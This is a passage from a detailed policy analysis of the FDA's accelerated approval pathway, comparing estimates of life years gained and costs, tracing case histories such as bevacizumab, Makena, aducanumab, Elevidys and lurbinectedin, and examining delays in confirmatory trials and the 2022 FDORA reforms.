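| Life years gained | 76,164 | 263,000 |
| Average gain per patient | 5.1 months | 3.5 months |
| Added cost | $20.1 billion | Not estimated |

The industry study has the larger total because it counts five times as many patients, although its average gain per patient is smaller. Medicare members receive a little over half of US cancer diagnoses, so doubling the Medicare result gives a rough national figure of 150,000 life years. This is near the bottom of the industry study's range, which Patterson and colleagues give as 148,000 to 368,000 under different assumptions. The industry study also covers six more years of approvals before 2012, which probably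 explains some of the remaining gap.

Naci's team criticises the industry study for leaving out 47% of the eligible indications. This matters less for the total than it might seem, because an omitted drug adds no life years. The Medicare model treats drugs without survival data the same way. But the omission also leaves out the patients who took those drugs, and it would inflate the total if some of those drugs shortened lives.

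A more serious criticism is that the industry study used survival results from non-randomised studies as well as randomised trials. If the patients in a single-arm trial were fitter than the earlier patients used for comparison, the model's estimate of the drug's benefit includes the extra survival due to their fitness.

The two approaches' results differ most for particular cancers. In *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in hematology*, Doherty, Martin and colleagues reran the industry model for blood cancers alone, with follow-up to June 2024. They estimated a gain of 144,381 life years, including about 50,000 in lymphoma, where the Medicare study found a loss. Most of the lymphoma gain came from Hodgkin lymphoma, in which they estimated that 8,816 patients gained 36,005 years, or about four years each. Hodgkin lymphoma often affects young adults, whom Medicare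 mostly doesn't cover, so both results could be roughly right for the patients they describe. But a gain of four years per patient deserves strong evidence, preferably from randomised trials.

Ortendahl and Epstein (2024), in *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, estimated that early access to breast cancer drugs gained patients nearly 160,000 life years, almost a hundred times the Medicare figure. They counted 233,305 patients of all ages, which explains a factor of about seven. The rest comes from their larger gain per patient, eight months compared with 19 days in the Medicare estimate. They included only drugs that later converted to regular approval, which excluded the failures, and they took the gain from each drug's confirmatory trial. Many of those trials enrol patients at an earlier stage of disease, so the patients who had early access may have gained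 less.

### Testing the assumptions

The 95% confidence interval for the Medicare total is narrow, from 71,520 to 80,658 life years. It reflects statistical uncertainty in the model's inputs, but a wrong assumption could change the total by much more than this range suggests.

The constant death rate is one such assumption, and it may understate the benefit of the best drugs. Some immune drugs do little for most patients but keep a minority alive for years. Suppose a cancer has a median survival of 12 months, and a drug does nothing for three-quarters of patients but prevents all deaths among the rest for at least five years. Over those five years, the true average gain is 10.8 months. An exponential curve fitted to the new median of 19 months gives a gain of 7.6 months, about 30% too low. The assumption can also overstate the gain when a drug only postpones deaths by a few months, because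 the two groups' survival then converges while the exponential curves stay apart.

Ending the count in 2022 also lowers the total. Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that* reports that extending the company's model to 2026 would raise its estimate by 45%, to 382,000 life years.

For drugs with only a single-arm trial, the Medicare study assumed that patients would otherwise have had no treatment. This counts each drug's whole price as a cost of the pathway, although many patients would have received an older drug. The study also assumed no life years gained where survival data were missing. Both assumptions make the cost per life year look worse. The second has a limited effect on total life years gained, because only 11,738 patients took drugs whose survival benefit was unknown. If each had gained the average five months, the total would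 rise by less than 7%. Naci's team also tried using plausible comparison treatments and predicting survival from surrogate endpoints, and reports that the findings remained stable.

Nivolumab, the largest contributor, had three accelerated approvals for melanoma, and the insurance claims did not always show which one a patient's treatment fell under. The main analysis assigned all of these patients to the indication with the biggest survival gain. Assigning them to the other indications raised the cost per life year.

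Neither study measures quality of life, so a drug that relieves pain without extending life counts as having no benefit, though fewer than 5% of the cancer drugs the FDA approved from 2000 to 2020 improved quality of life. The omission can also make a drug look better than it is. If patients rated their extra time at 70% of the value of healthy time, the Medicare figure would rise to about $376,000 per year of healthy life.

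The models include some of the harm from ineffective drugs. If a drug's side effects killed more trial patients than the drug saved, the survival results show a loss, as they did for four of the 90 indications. The models leave out side effects that make patients ill without killing them. Medicare patients are also older and often frailer than people in trials, so a drug may harm them more. The cost estimates exclude tests, monitoring, hospital care for side effects and whatever patients paid themselves.

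Both studies also assume that, without accelerated approval, each working drug would have arrived on the date when the FDA converted its approval to a regular one. So the longer the FDA takes to confirm a good drug, the more life years the pathway seems to have gained. If early sales slowed the confirmatory trial, some of that gain isn't real. But some drugs might never have been developed without the prospect of early sales, and the models leave out that benefit.

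### Three approvals out of ninety

Three approvals accounted for 52,107 of the 76,164 life years gained in the Medicare study, or 68.4%. They were nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed given with pembrolizumab and carboplatin for lung cancer. The other 87 indications accounted for the remaining 24,057. Patients gained an average of six months or more from only ten indications, and less than six months from another 35. In the model, 41 showed no gain, partly because survival data were missing.

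The gains in the industry estimate are also spread unevenly. Johnson & Johnson reports that drugs with orphan status, a designation for treatments of rare diseases, gained 145,413 life years for 264,061 patients. These patients were 29% of the total and received 55% of the life years gained.

An average that depends on so few large successes is a poor predictor of the next set of approvals. Without the melanoma drugs, the cost per life year in the Medicare study would have been about $466,000 instead of $263,000. A stricter FDA would have lost none of the life years by rejecting the 41 indications with no estimated gain, but it would have lost two-thirds of them by delaying the three big successes until their trials finished.

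Recognising the large successes early would therefore be very valuable. Medicare spent $6.7 billion on the indications that proved to extend survival. If those indications produced nearly all the life years gained, a regulator with perfect foresight could have achieved nearly the same gain for about $88,000 per life year, which is good value by the usual US standard.

Regulators have only rough guides to a drug's prospects, such as the quality of the early trial and the size of the effect on tumours. People interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues considered it a warning sign when a company turns to accelerated approval as a "salvage option" after its evidence falls short of what regular approval requires. All these indicators predict conversion to regular approval better than they predict longer survival, and about half of the 51 converted indications in the Medicare study had no evidence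 of a survival benefit.

Knowing how a drug works would not have been enough to predict which approvals would be most valuable either. The three most valuable approvals all involved nivolumab or pembrolizumab, which are both immune checkpoint inhibitors, but the same class of drugs accounts for about a quarter of the cancer indications withdrawn by August 2024.

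## Seven drugs approved on early measures

Unlike totals and averages, the histories of seven drugs show what happens between a promising early result and the FDA's final decision. Doctors and regulators remember these drugs because something went unusually well or badly, so the cases show how failures happen but not how often they happen.

### Imatinib

Chronic myeloid leukaemia begins when two chromosomes in a blood-forming cell swap pieces. The swap leaves one of them unusually short (the Philadelphia chromosome) and fuses two genes into one. The fused gene makes an enzyme that is always on, which keeps the cell multiplying. In 1990, experiments in mice showed that this gene alone could cause leukaemia. Ten-year survival on the older chemotherapy drugs was roughly 10 to 20%, according to *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026), a review with one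 co-author from the drug's maker, Novartis.

Imatinib blocks the enzyme. The first trial began in June 1998 with 83 patients for whom interferon, the previous standard drug, had failed or who could not tolerate it. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took 300 milligrams or more. Three more studies followed in about 1,000 patients, and the agency granted accelerated approval in May 2001 after reviewing the drug for less than three months. In its announcement, the FDA (2001) cautioned that it still needed studies of whether patients lived longer. It converted the approval 31 months later, according to FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit*, a list of conversions.

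A randomised trial, IRIS, was already running when the FDA approved imatinib. It compared the drug with interferon plus a chemotherapy drug in 1,106 newly diagnosed patients, who were at an earlier stage than those covered by the first approval. After 18 months, doctors could find no cells with the Philadelphia chromosome in an estimated 76% of patients on imatinib and 15% of those on the combination.

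Nearly two-thirds of the comparison group then switched to imatinib, typically within a year of starting treatment. *Long-Term Outcomes of Imatinib Treatment for Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* (Hochhaus, Larson and colleagues, 2017) estimated ten-year survival at 83.3% in the imatinib group and 78.8% in the comparison group. That gap may understate imatinib's benefit, because most of the comparison patients had taken it too.

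The better evidence comes from outside the trial. Before imatinib, few patients lived ten years. The US death rate from the disease fell from 0.9 per 100,000 people in 1996 to 0.4 in 2006. The investigators lost track of 111 of the 553 patients assigned to imatinib, but even if all 111 had died right after their last contact, 64% of the group would have survived ten years.

The early measure has been less useful for judging imatinib's successors. Dasatinib, a more potent drug, cleared the Philadelphia chromosome in 77% of newly diagnosed patients within a year, compared with 66% on imatinib. But neither dasatinib nor other drugs of its generation have been shown to extend survival when they replace imatinib as the first treatment. As Prentice warned, a surrogate that works for one comparison of treatments may not work for another.

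### Bevacizumab (Avastin)

Bevacizumab hinders the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. The FDA had already approved it for colon and lung cancer when its maker, Genentech, applied to add breast cancer that had spread. In the randomised trial E2100, women took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab extended median progression-free survival by 5.5 months and roughly halved the rate of progression or death (hazard ratio 0.48). The hazard ratio for death alone was 0.87, but its confidence interval, 0.72 to 1.05, is compatible with no effect on survival.

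There were reasons for doubt. An earlier trial, in women who had already had several treatments, had found no significant gain in progression-free or overall survival. The E2100 investigators had also stopped their trial early, after 65% of the planned number of progressions and deaths. In *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, Pazdur (2010) later suggested that the result might have been a "random high". A trial's estimate of a drug's benefit moves up and down as results come in, so investigators who stop when it looks good are more likely to overestimate the benefit.

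The FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval. The agency approved the drug anyway in February 2008, on condition that two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, show either a similar delay in progression or longer survival. Both trials had already begun, and the FDA received their results in November 2009, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*.

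| Trial | Chemotherapy given with bevacizumab | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Gain in median progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1 | A taxane or an anthracycline | 0.64 | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 months |

Bevacizumab delayed progression in each of these comparisons, probably not by chance. The benefit also shrank less when measured by hazard ratios than by medians, because a median reflects only the point at which half the patients have progressed or died. But none of the trials showed longer survival. Pazdur weighed a delay of one to three months against a 26% increase in severe, life-threatening or fatal side effects of the kinds associated with bevacizumab in E2100. About one woman in 100 in the breast cancer trials died because of the drug.

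Genentech also had no evidence that women felt better. The trials could hardly have produced any, because the investigators didn't record symptoms of progression and the women had few or no symptoms when they enrolled.

In July 2010, the advisers voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal, and in December the FDA proposed it. Genentech demanded a hearing, which took place in June 2011. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that the advisers there voted 6 to 0 against the drug. *FDA Revokes Avastin Approval for Breast Cancer* (Stein, 2011) described how women who believed bevacizumab was helping them appealed to the agency to keep it. FDA's *Questions and Answers about Avastin* (2010) had explained that such accounts could not show whether the drug worked, because the women were also taking chemotherapy and nobody could tell which drug had helped.

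FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer on November 18, 2011, two years after the results arrived. The drug stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer.

The FDA has converted many other accelerated approvals to full approval based on progression-free survival. In this case it had said in advance how large the gain needed to be, which made a failure easier to recognise. It also helped that both confirmatory trials were under way at approval, because the results came within 21 months.

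### Makena

Makena is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected weekly into pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The early measure was the length of the pregnancy, and the hoped-for benefit was fewer deaths and serious illnesses among babies.

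When the investigators planned the trial, they expected about 37% of untreated women to deliver early. Women on Makena delivered early at about that rate, so the apparent benefit came from a placebo group that did much worse than expected.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, took about nine years to enrol some 1,700 women. Few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo when their own doctors could prescribe the drug, so most participants came from other countries, particularly Russia and Ukraine. The results came out in March 2019. Among women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Serious complications or death affected 5.6% of babies in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group.

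Covis, which had by then acquired Makena, blamed the failure on differences between the women in the two trials and argued that the drug might still help those at high risk, according to BioSpace's *FDA Keeps Jazz’s SCLC Treatment on the Market Despite Failed Confirmatory Trial*. Early approval had helped create this argument, because making the drug available to American women pushed the trial abroad, which let Covis say that it had tested the wrong women.

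The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and Covis asked for a hearing. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug. BioSpace reported that they would not have recommended approval in 2011 if they had seen both trials. The FDA removed Makena in April 2023, four years after the trial failed and twelve years after approval.

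### Aducanumab (Aduhelm) and lecanemab

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid builds up in plaques in the brain. Researchers have argued for decades over how much the plaques contribute to dementia. Aducanumab is an antibody that removes the plaques. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients in total. Biogen stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

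Biogen then analysed a larger dataset that had come in by the time the trials stopped. Patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but slightly more in ENGAGE. The drug removed a large amount of amyloid in both trials, so plaque removal alone could not explain why patients seemed to benefit in only one. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of patients on the high dose, though most had no symptoms from them.

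Biogen applied for regular approval. In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 advisers voted to accept EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug worked. In June 2021, the agency granted accelerated approval instead, on the grounds that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. As Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount, a congressional investigation later raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval as a workaround because the evidence was too weak for regular approval, and Congress tightened the law in 2022.

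Biogen had until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year, and Medicare covered it only for patients in clinical trials, so few people took it. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the confirmatory trial, so aducanumab left the market without anyone establishing whether it worked.

Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, is another antibody that removes amyloid. Its main trial, Clarity AD, followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease for 18 months and scored their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale. Patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points, 27% less than the 1.66 points for those on placebo. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.6% of patients on the drug and 1.7% of those on placebo.

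The FDA granted lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, based on amyloid removal in an earlier trial, and converted it to traditional approval in July. The Clarity AD results had come out before the accelerated approval, so doctors never had to prescribe lecanemab based on amyloid scans alone.

Lecanemab's success makes the FDA's decision to rely on amyloid look more reasonable than it did in 2021. It doesn't show that aducanumab worked, although aducanumab's difference from placebo in EMERGE, 0.39 points, was close to lecanemab's 0.45. Aducanumab may have been about as good as lecanemab if ENGAGE failed by chance, or useless if EMERGE succeeded by chance, and the abandoned trial could have settled the question.

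Doctors also disagree about whether patients or their families would notice a half-point difference on an 18-point scale. An amyloid scan can show that a drug has removed plaques, but it gives little idea of whether the benefit is large enough to justify regular infusions and a risk of brain swelling.

### Elevidys

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy can't make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres from damage. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens. Elevidys, from Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a virus to carry a gene for a shortened form of the protein into muscle cells. Patients receive it in a single infusion, priced at $3.2 million.

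In a randomised trial of 41 boys aged four to seven, the treated boys' muscles made the shortened protein, but their movement did not improve significantly more than that of boys on placebo. The results looked better among boys aged four and five. In June 2023, the FDA granted accelerated approval for that age group, using the amount of the shortened protein in muscle as the surrogate endpoint.

FDA reviewers had opposed the approval. The shortened protein was engineered, so they had no natural cases to show how much of it a boy would need to walk for longer. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them.

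Results from the confirmatory trial, EMBARK, came out in October 2023. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys gained 2.6 points in a year and boys on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could get up from the floor. These abilities matter to a child, but when researchers measure many outcomes, a few are likely to look good by chance.

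In June 2024, Marks overruled reviewers again, and the FDA widened its approval of Elevidys based on a trial that had missed its main goal. The drug received regular approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

In 2025, two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. Doctors set the dose by weight, so older boys receive more of the virus, which may have raised their risk. In July, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, then allowed them to resume for patients who could walk. In November, it removed the indication for patients who could not walk, kept the one for patients aged four and over who can, and added a boxed warning about liver failure.

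Elevidys is a one-time treatment, so withdrawing it protects only patients who have not yet had it. Women on bevacizumab could stop taking it when the evidence changed, but a boy who has had Elevidys can't have the gene removed, and his immune reaction to the virus that delivered it may rule out a better gene therapy later.

### Lurbinectedin (Zepzelca)

Lurbinectedin is a chemotherapy drug for small cell lung cancer, an aggressive disease that usually returns after the first treatment. The early evidence came from a single-arm trial of 105 patients whose cancer had come back or kept growing. *Canadian Consensus Recommendations on the Management of Extensive-Stage Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports a response rate of 35.2%, a median response duration of 5.3 months and median survival of 9.3 months. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2020.

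Six months later, the randomised trial ATLANTIS failed. Patients on lurbinectedin plus another chemotherapy drug, doxorubicin, lived a median of 8.6 months, compared with 7.6 months on standard chemotherapy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In 2022, a law firm petitioned the FDA to withdraw the drug. The agency refused, noting that ATLANTIS had used a lower dose than the approved one and that patients still had few alternatives. BioSpace quotes its reply that a failed trial "does not necessarily mean that the drug is not effective". This was fair, since ATLANTIS had not tested lurbinectedin alone at the approved dose. But it also meant that the FDA had approved the drug while the trial intended to confirm its benefit was testing a different treatment regimen.

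The replacement trial, LAGOON, did use the approved dose. It randomised 724 patients to lurbinectedin alone, a lower dose of lurbinectedin with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or standard chemotherapy. The drug's US seller, Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), announced the results in June:

| | Median survival | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | Patients with severe treatment-related side effects |
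|---|---|---|---|
| Lurbinectedin alone | 8.7 months | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) | 35% |
| Lurbinectedin with irinotecan | 10.9 months | 0.90 (0.73 to 1.12) | 63% |
| Standard chemotherapy | 10.7 months | – | 64% |

Jazz said that LAGOON, unlike the first trial, had included patients whose cancer had spread to the brain or spinal cord, and that the comparison group had done better than past experience suggested. Among patients without such spread, those on lurbinectedin alone lived a median of 9.6 months, and those on older drugs lived 10.7 months. The lurbinectedin figure was almost the same as the 9.3 months in the first trial, but that trial had only one arm, so doctors in 2020 had no fair comparison with older drugs.

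Lurbinectedin alone caused severe side effects in far fewer patients. Some people might accept a small risk of a shorter life in return for gentler treatment, but LAGOON's results did not rule out a substantial loss of survival. In patients whose cancer had reached the brain or spinal cord, the death rate was 79% higher on lurbinectedin than on standard chemotherapy.

In August, Jazz said it would ask the FDA to remove the indication, and the agency withdrew it on September 30, 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The withdrawal came less than four months after LAGOON's results came out, but almost six years after ATLANTIS failed.

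Lurbinectedin is still approved for another use. In the IMforte trial, 483 patients whose cancer had not grown during their first treatment took the immune drug atezolizumab, with or without lurbinectedin, to hold the disease back. Median survival was 13.2 months with lurbinectedin and 10.6 months without it (Conroy, 2026). The FDA granted regular approval for this use in October 2025. The drug therefore succeeded in a trial at an earlier stage of the disease but failed in the trial in the original patients. For other drugs, the FDA has accepted earlier-stage trials as confirmation. Had it accepted IMforte as confirmation of lurbinectedin's first approval, the drug might still be approved for patients whose lives it doesn't extend.

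### Effect size, mechanism and pressure

| Drug | Early effect | Understanding of the mechanism | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imatinib | Normal blood counts in 53 of 54 patients | Blocks the enzyme that drives the disease | Much longer survival |
| Bevacizumab | 5.5 more months before progression | Restricts tumours' blood supply; effect on survival uncertain | Smaller delay, no longer survival |
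| Makena | Births before 37 weeks cut from 55% to 36% | Unknown | No benefit |
| Aducanumab | Amyloid removed | Role of amyloid disputed | Never settled |
| Lecanemab | Amyloid removed | Role of amyloid disputed | Decline slowed by 27% |
| Elevidys | New protein in muscle | Cause of disease known; value of the shortened protein unknown | Main goal missed |
| Lurbinectedin | Tumours shrank in 35% of patients | Kills cancer cells; effect on survival uncertain | No longer survival |

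A large early effect did not guarantee that later trials would find the same. Bevacizumab halved the rate of progression or death in its first breast cancer trial, and Makena cut preterm births by a third, but each result came from a single trial and later trials did not match it. Imatinib's effect was even larger, and three more studies had supported it before the FDA approved the drug.

Knowing the cause of a disease was not enough either. Researchers were as sure of the cause of Duchenne as they were of the cause of chronic myeloid leukaemia. But they also had good reason to think imatinib would kill the leukaemia cells, because those cells depended on the enzyme it blocks, whereas they were guessing how well the shortened protein produced by Elevidys could do the work of the full one.

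Pressure from patients was a poor guide to whether a drug worked. Leukaemia patients petitioned Novartis in 1999 to produce more imatinib, which turned out to work. Women with breast cancer and parents of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy campaigned just as hard for drugs with much weaker evidence.

Resistance from makers had a clearer effect because it slowed removal. After the FDA proposed withdrawal, Genentech's challenge kept bevacizumab's breast cancer indication in place for another 11 months, and Covis kept Makena on sale for two and a half years. Jazz gave up lurbinectedin's first indication without contesting the withdrawal, but by then it had less to lose. Fierce Pharma's *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga, Jazz and PharmaMar lung cancer drug* reported that the newer use was driving sales growth while the original use was declining, and a competing drug had won regular approval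 for the same patients. Covis, by contrast, had no other approved use for Makena.

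## Whether promised follow-up studies were done and failed drugs removed

By May 2022, makers had completed the confirmatory trials for half of the 278 drug applications granted accelerated approval by the FDA's drug centre from 1992 to 2021, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). RAPS put the average time to completion at 48 months. Another 35 approvals had been withdrawn, and 104 applications still had unfinished trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four of these were between five and nearly twelve years late.

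Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose follow-up trials were late. Some of those drugs may work, but the insurers paid for them without knowing whether they did.

The inspector general's figure of 35 in 104 is hard to interpret because it covers only applications with unfinished trials. Thirty-five had trials past their due dates, and the other 69 had trials that were not due yet. The share of all trials that missed their deadlines is a more useful measure. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome found that about half of the confirmatory trials for drugs approved from 2012 to 2021 were late, as RAPS reported in 2023.

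Even that measure depends on how much time the FDA allowed, as Avorn, a Harvard professor of medicine, pointed out in CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*. The FDA gave Biogen nine years to finish its trial of aducanumab, so the trial could not have counted as late before 2030.

Many trials finish late because they start late. NPR (2022) found that 50 of the outstanding confirmatory studies, or 42%, either began more than a year after approval or had not begun. Nineteen had not begun at least three years after approval.

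The lymphoma drug pralatrexate (Folotyn) is an extreme case of delay. The FDA approved it in 2009 with no confirmatory trial running. Doctors then made it part of standard treatment, which left few patients willing to be randomised. The maker had also not worked out what dose to test in combination with other drugs. Another company took over the drug in 2019 and, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, has agreed with the FDA on a trial that should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

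### Tavneos and the wider backlog

Required follow-up studies also run late outside accelerated approval. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that hundreds of required studies were behind schedule, based on an analysis of FDA data by the newsroom KFF Health News. The total covers medical devices as well as drugs, and safety studies as well as tests of benefit, so it is not a count of overdue confirmatory trials.

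The article's leading example is avacopan (Tavneos), a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA gave it regular approval in October 2021, although some of the agency's own experts objected that the safety data were limited. The agency required a further safety study of 300 patients to measure liver damage, among other harms, but by autumn 2025 the maker had enrolled only 21. By then doctors were using the drug widely enough for the FDA to identify dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to it.

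In April 2026, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Tavneos, saying that nobody had shown the drug to be effective and that the application contained "untrue statements of material fact". According to epocrates' *FDA proposes Tavneos market withdrawal* (2026), the centre believes that study staff who knew which patients were getting the drug manipulated the results of the main trial. Amgen (2026), which owns the maker, contested the proposal in July. The drug stays on sale unless the company withdraws it or the FDA commissioner orders its removal. The fast withdrawal procedure doesn't apply because it covers only accelerated approvals.

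Tavneos is therefore evidence about follow-up studies in general. Reuters Health reported that 20% of 614 follow-up studies the FDA ordered in 2009 and 2010 never started, although the agency disputed the researchers' account.

### Why checking weakens once a drug is on sale

The recruitment problem that sent Makena's trial abroad is common. In Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval*, Fashoyin-Aje, who helped run one of the FDA's cancer divisions, said it may be unrealistic to expect seriously ill people to join a trial that might give them an inferior treatment when they can get the new drug commercially.

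The maker also has a financial reason not to hurry its follow-up trial. Parikh, an oncologist, and his colleagues followed prescribing for 29 cancer indications. On average, prescribing rose by 23 percentage points after accelerated approval but by only 1 point after conversion. If sales follow the same pattern, a company that finishes its trial risks 23 points of sales to gain one. On those numbers alone, it would have to be about 96% sure of success (23/24) to have any reason to hurry.

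Companies do have other reasons to finish confirmatory trials. A trial in patients at an earlier stage of disease can open a larger market, and a good result helps in arguments with insurers. But these reasons are weakest when a company doubts its own drug, which is when patients most need an answer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite research that links late confirmation to low clinical benefit and to safety concerns at the time of approval.

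Patients may also resist a drug's removal. In 2025, when the FDA demanded that Elevidys shipments stop without using the withdrawal procedure, parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the agency partly reversed its decision. Insurers could restrict the use of unverified drugs in the meantime, but several told Kaltenboeck's team that they had become less strict about cancer drugs because patients often won their appeals.

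### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in late 2022. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* attributes the law partly to some companies having neither a final trial protocol nor a single patient enrolled more than a year after their drugs were approved.

**Trials under way before approval.** The law lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, counts a trial as under way if it has a completion date consistent with diligent work, the company has shown progress towards that date, and enrolment has begun. If the FDA has asked for a trial to be under way and it isn't, the agency does not intend to approve the drug. Anbil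 adds that the agency may sometimes want enrolment to be complete.

*Stakeholders ask FDA to consolidate accelerated approval guidances, clarify trial assessments* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that companies and other interested groups asked the FDA to clarify when a trial counts as under way. A trial can still stall after enrolling its first patients, as the Tavneos study did after enrolling 21.

The requirement is hardest on small companies that need income from a drug to pay for its trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes elamipretide, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 Americans. The company had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review of another drug, but it would receive the voucher only if elamipretide was approved. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to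 start enrolling patients.

**Public reports and penalties.** Companies now report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has to publish the information. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, notes that failing to run the trial with due diligence or report on time is now a prohibited act. The threat of a fine is weaker than it looks, because the FDA would have to sue to impose one. AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement* points to a Supreme Court ruling, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, under which only courts can impose such penalties.

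**Faster withdrawal.** Before the reform, a company could ask for a public hearing after the FDA formally proposed to withdraw its drug. The new procedure lets the agency skip that hearing. Makers have contested a withdrawal only three times. Under the old rules, the time from proposal to removal was 11 months for bevacizumab and 30 months for Makena. The myeloma drug melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto) took seven months, and in February 2024 it became the first drug the FDA removed under the new rules. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024* records that senior officials thought the new procedure was better, mainly because it used less of the agency's limited resources.

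One case is weak evidence, and those seven months exclude the time before the FDA made its proposal. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* explains that the agency still calls a meeting of outside advisers first.

The FDA also has to decide to act when a follow-up trial fails or is late. Trials of obeticholic acid (Ocaliva), a liver drug, failed to confirm a benefit in 2024. The FDA refused to grant it full approval but left it on sale. The maker withdrew it in 2025 at the FDA's request, after further safety concerns. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirming the benefit of eteplirsen, its first Duchenne drug, but still sells it under the approval the FDA granted in 2016. In November 2025, Sarepta published results from trials of two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, the difference in stair climbing between patients on the drugs and patients on placebo was not statistically significant. Sarepta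 still plans to seek full approval for both drugs.

The law set up a council of senior FDA officials to keep the use of accelerated approval consistent. It met three times in 2024. Its chair that year was Peter Marks, who also overruled reviewers to widen the approval of Elevidys. In a 2025 follow-up, the HHS inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two of the three drugs have left the market, and the trial of the third is late. The inspector general recommended that the FDA specify which applications must go to the council.

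### Whether the law shortened the delays

Withdrawals of failed drugs sped up before the law existed. The inspector general counted 35 withdrawals up to May 2022, 18 of them since January 2021. In 2021, the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence launched Project Confirm, which monitors accelerated approvals in cancer. Around that time, the agency began pressing companies to give up approved uses whose trials had failed. Genentech withdrew atezolizumab for one group of bladder cancer patients, and Merck withdrew pembrolizumab for some patients with stomach cancer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer withdrawals from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since.

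Companies made most of these withdrawals voluntarily after the FDA asked them to, which it could already do without new powers. The threat of a faster withdrawal procedure may have encouraged some of the later ones. But withdrawals began rising almost two years before Congress passed the law, so the FDA's willingness to press companies probably explains more of the rise than the law does.

The cancer division also pushed for early follow-up trials before the draft guidance appeared. Its director, Pazdur, said he would refuse accelerated approval to a drug without such a trial under way, even if the drug looked safe and effective, according to Citeline.

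It is too early to tell whether FDORA has made trials finish sooner. The faster verdicts that Jenei and colleagues found for 2014–2024 come largely from drugs approved before the law. A drug approved in January 2023 reached the typical conversion time of about three years only in 2026. Deshmukh's team said researchers would need to monitor whether delays fell, and repeating their count would be the obvious test.

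A shorter time between a drug's approval and the verdict on it doesn't necessarily mean the verdict came sooner. If the FDA delays an approval by six months so the follow-up trial can begin first, that time falls by six months even if the date of the verdict doesn't change. Fewer patients take an unverified drug, but patients who would have benefited wait longer for it.

Easier tests would also shorten delays. Parikh and a colleague compared the requirements the FDA attached to cancer approvals. Companies were more likely to submit their studies on time, and to have the approvals converted to regular ones, when the requirements were less rigorous and allowed measures other than overall or progression-free survival. The FDA's leniency did not seem to depend on how rare the disease was or how hard recruitment would be.

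The FDA may also lack the people to use its new powers. In *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the agency was still short of staff in November 2026 after mass departures in 2025.

### What doctors did after a trial failed

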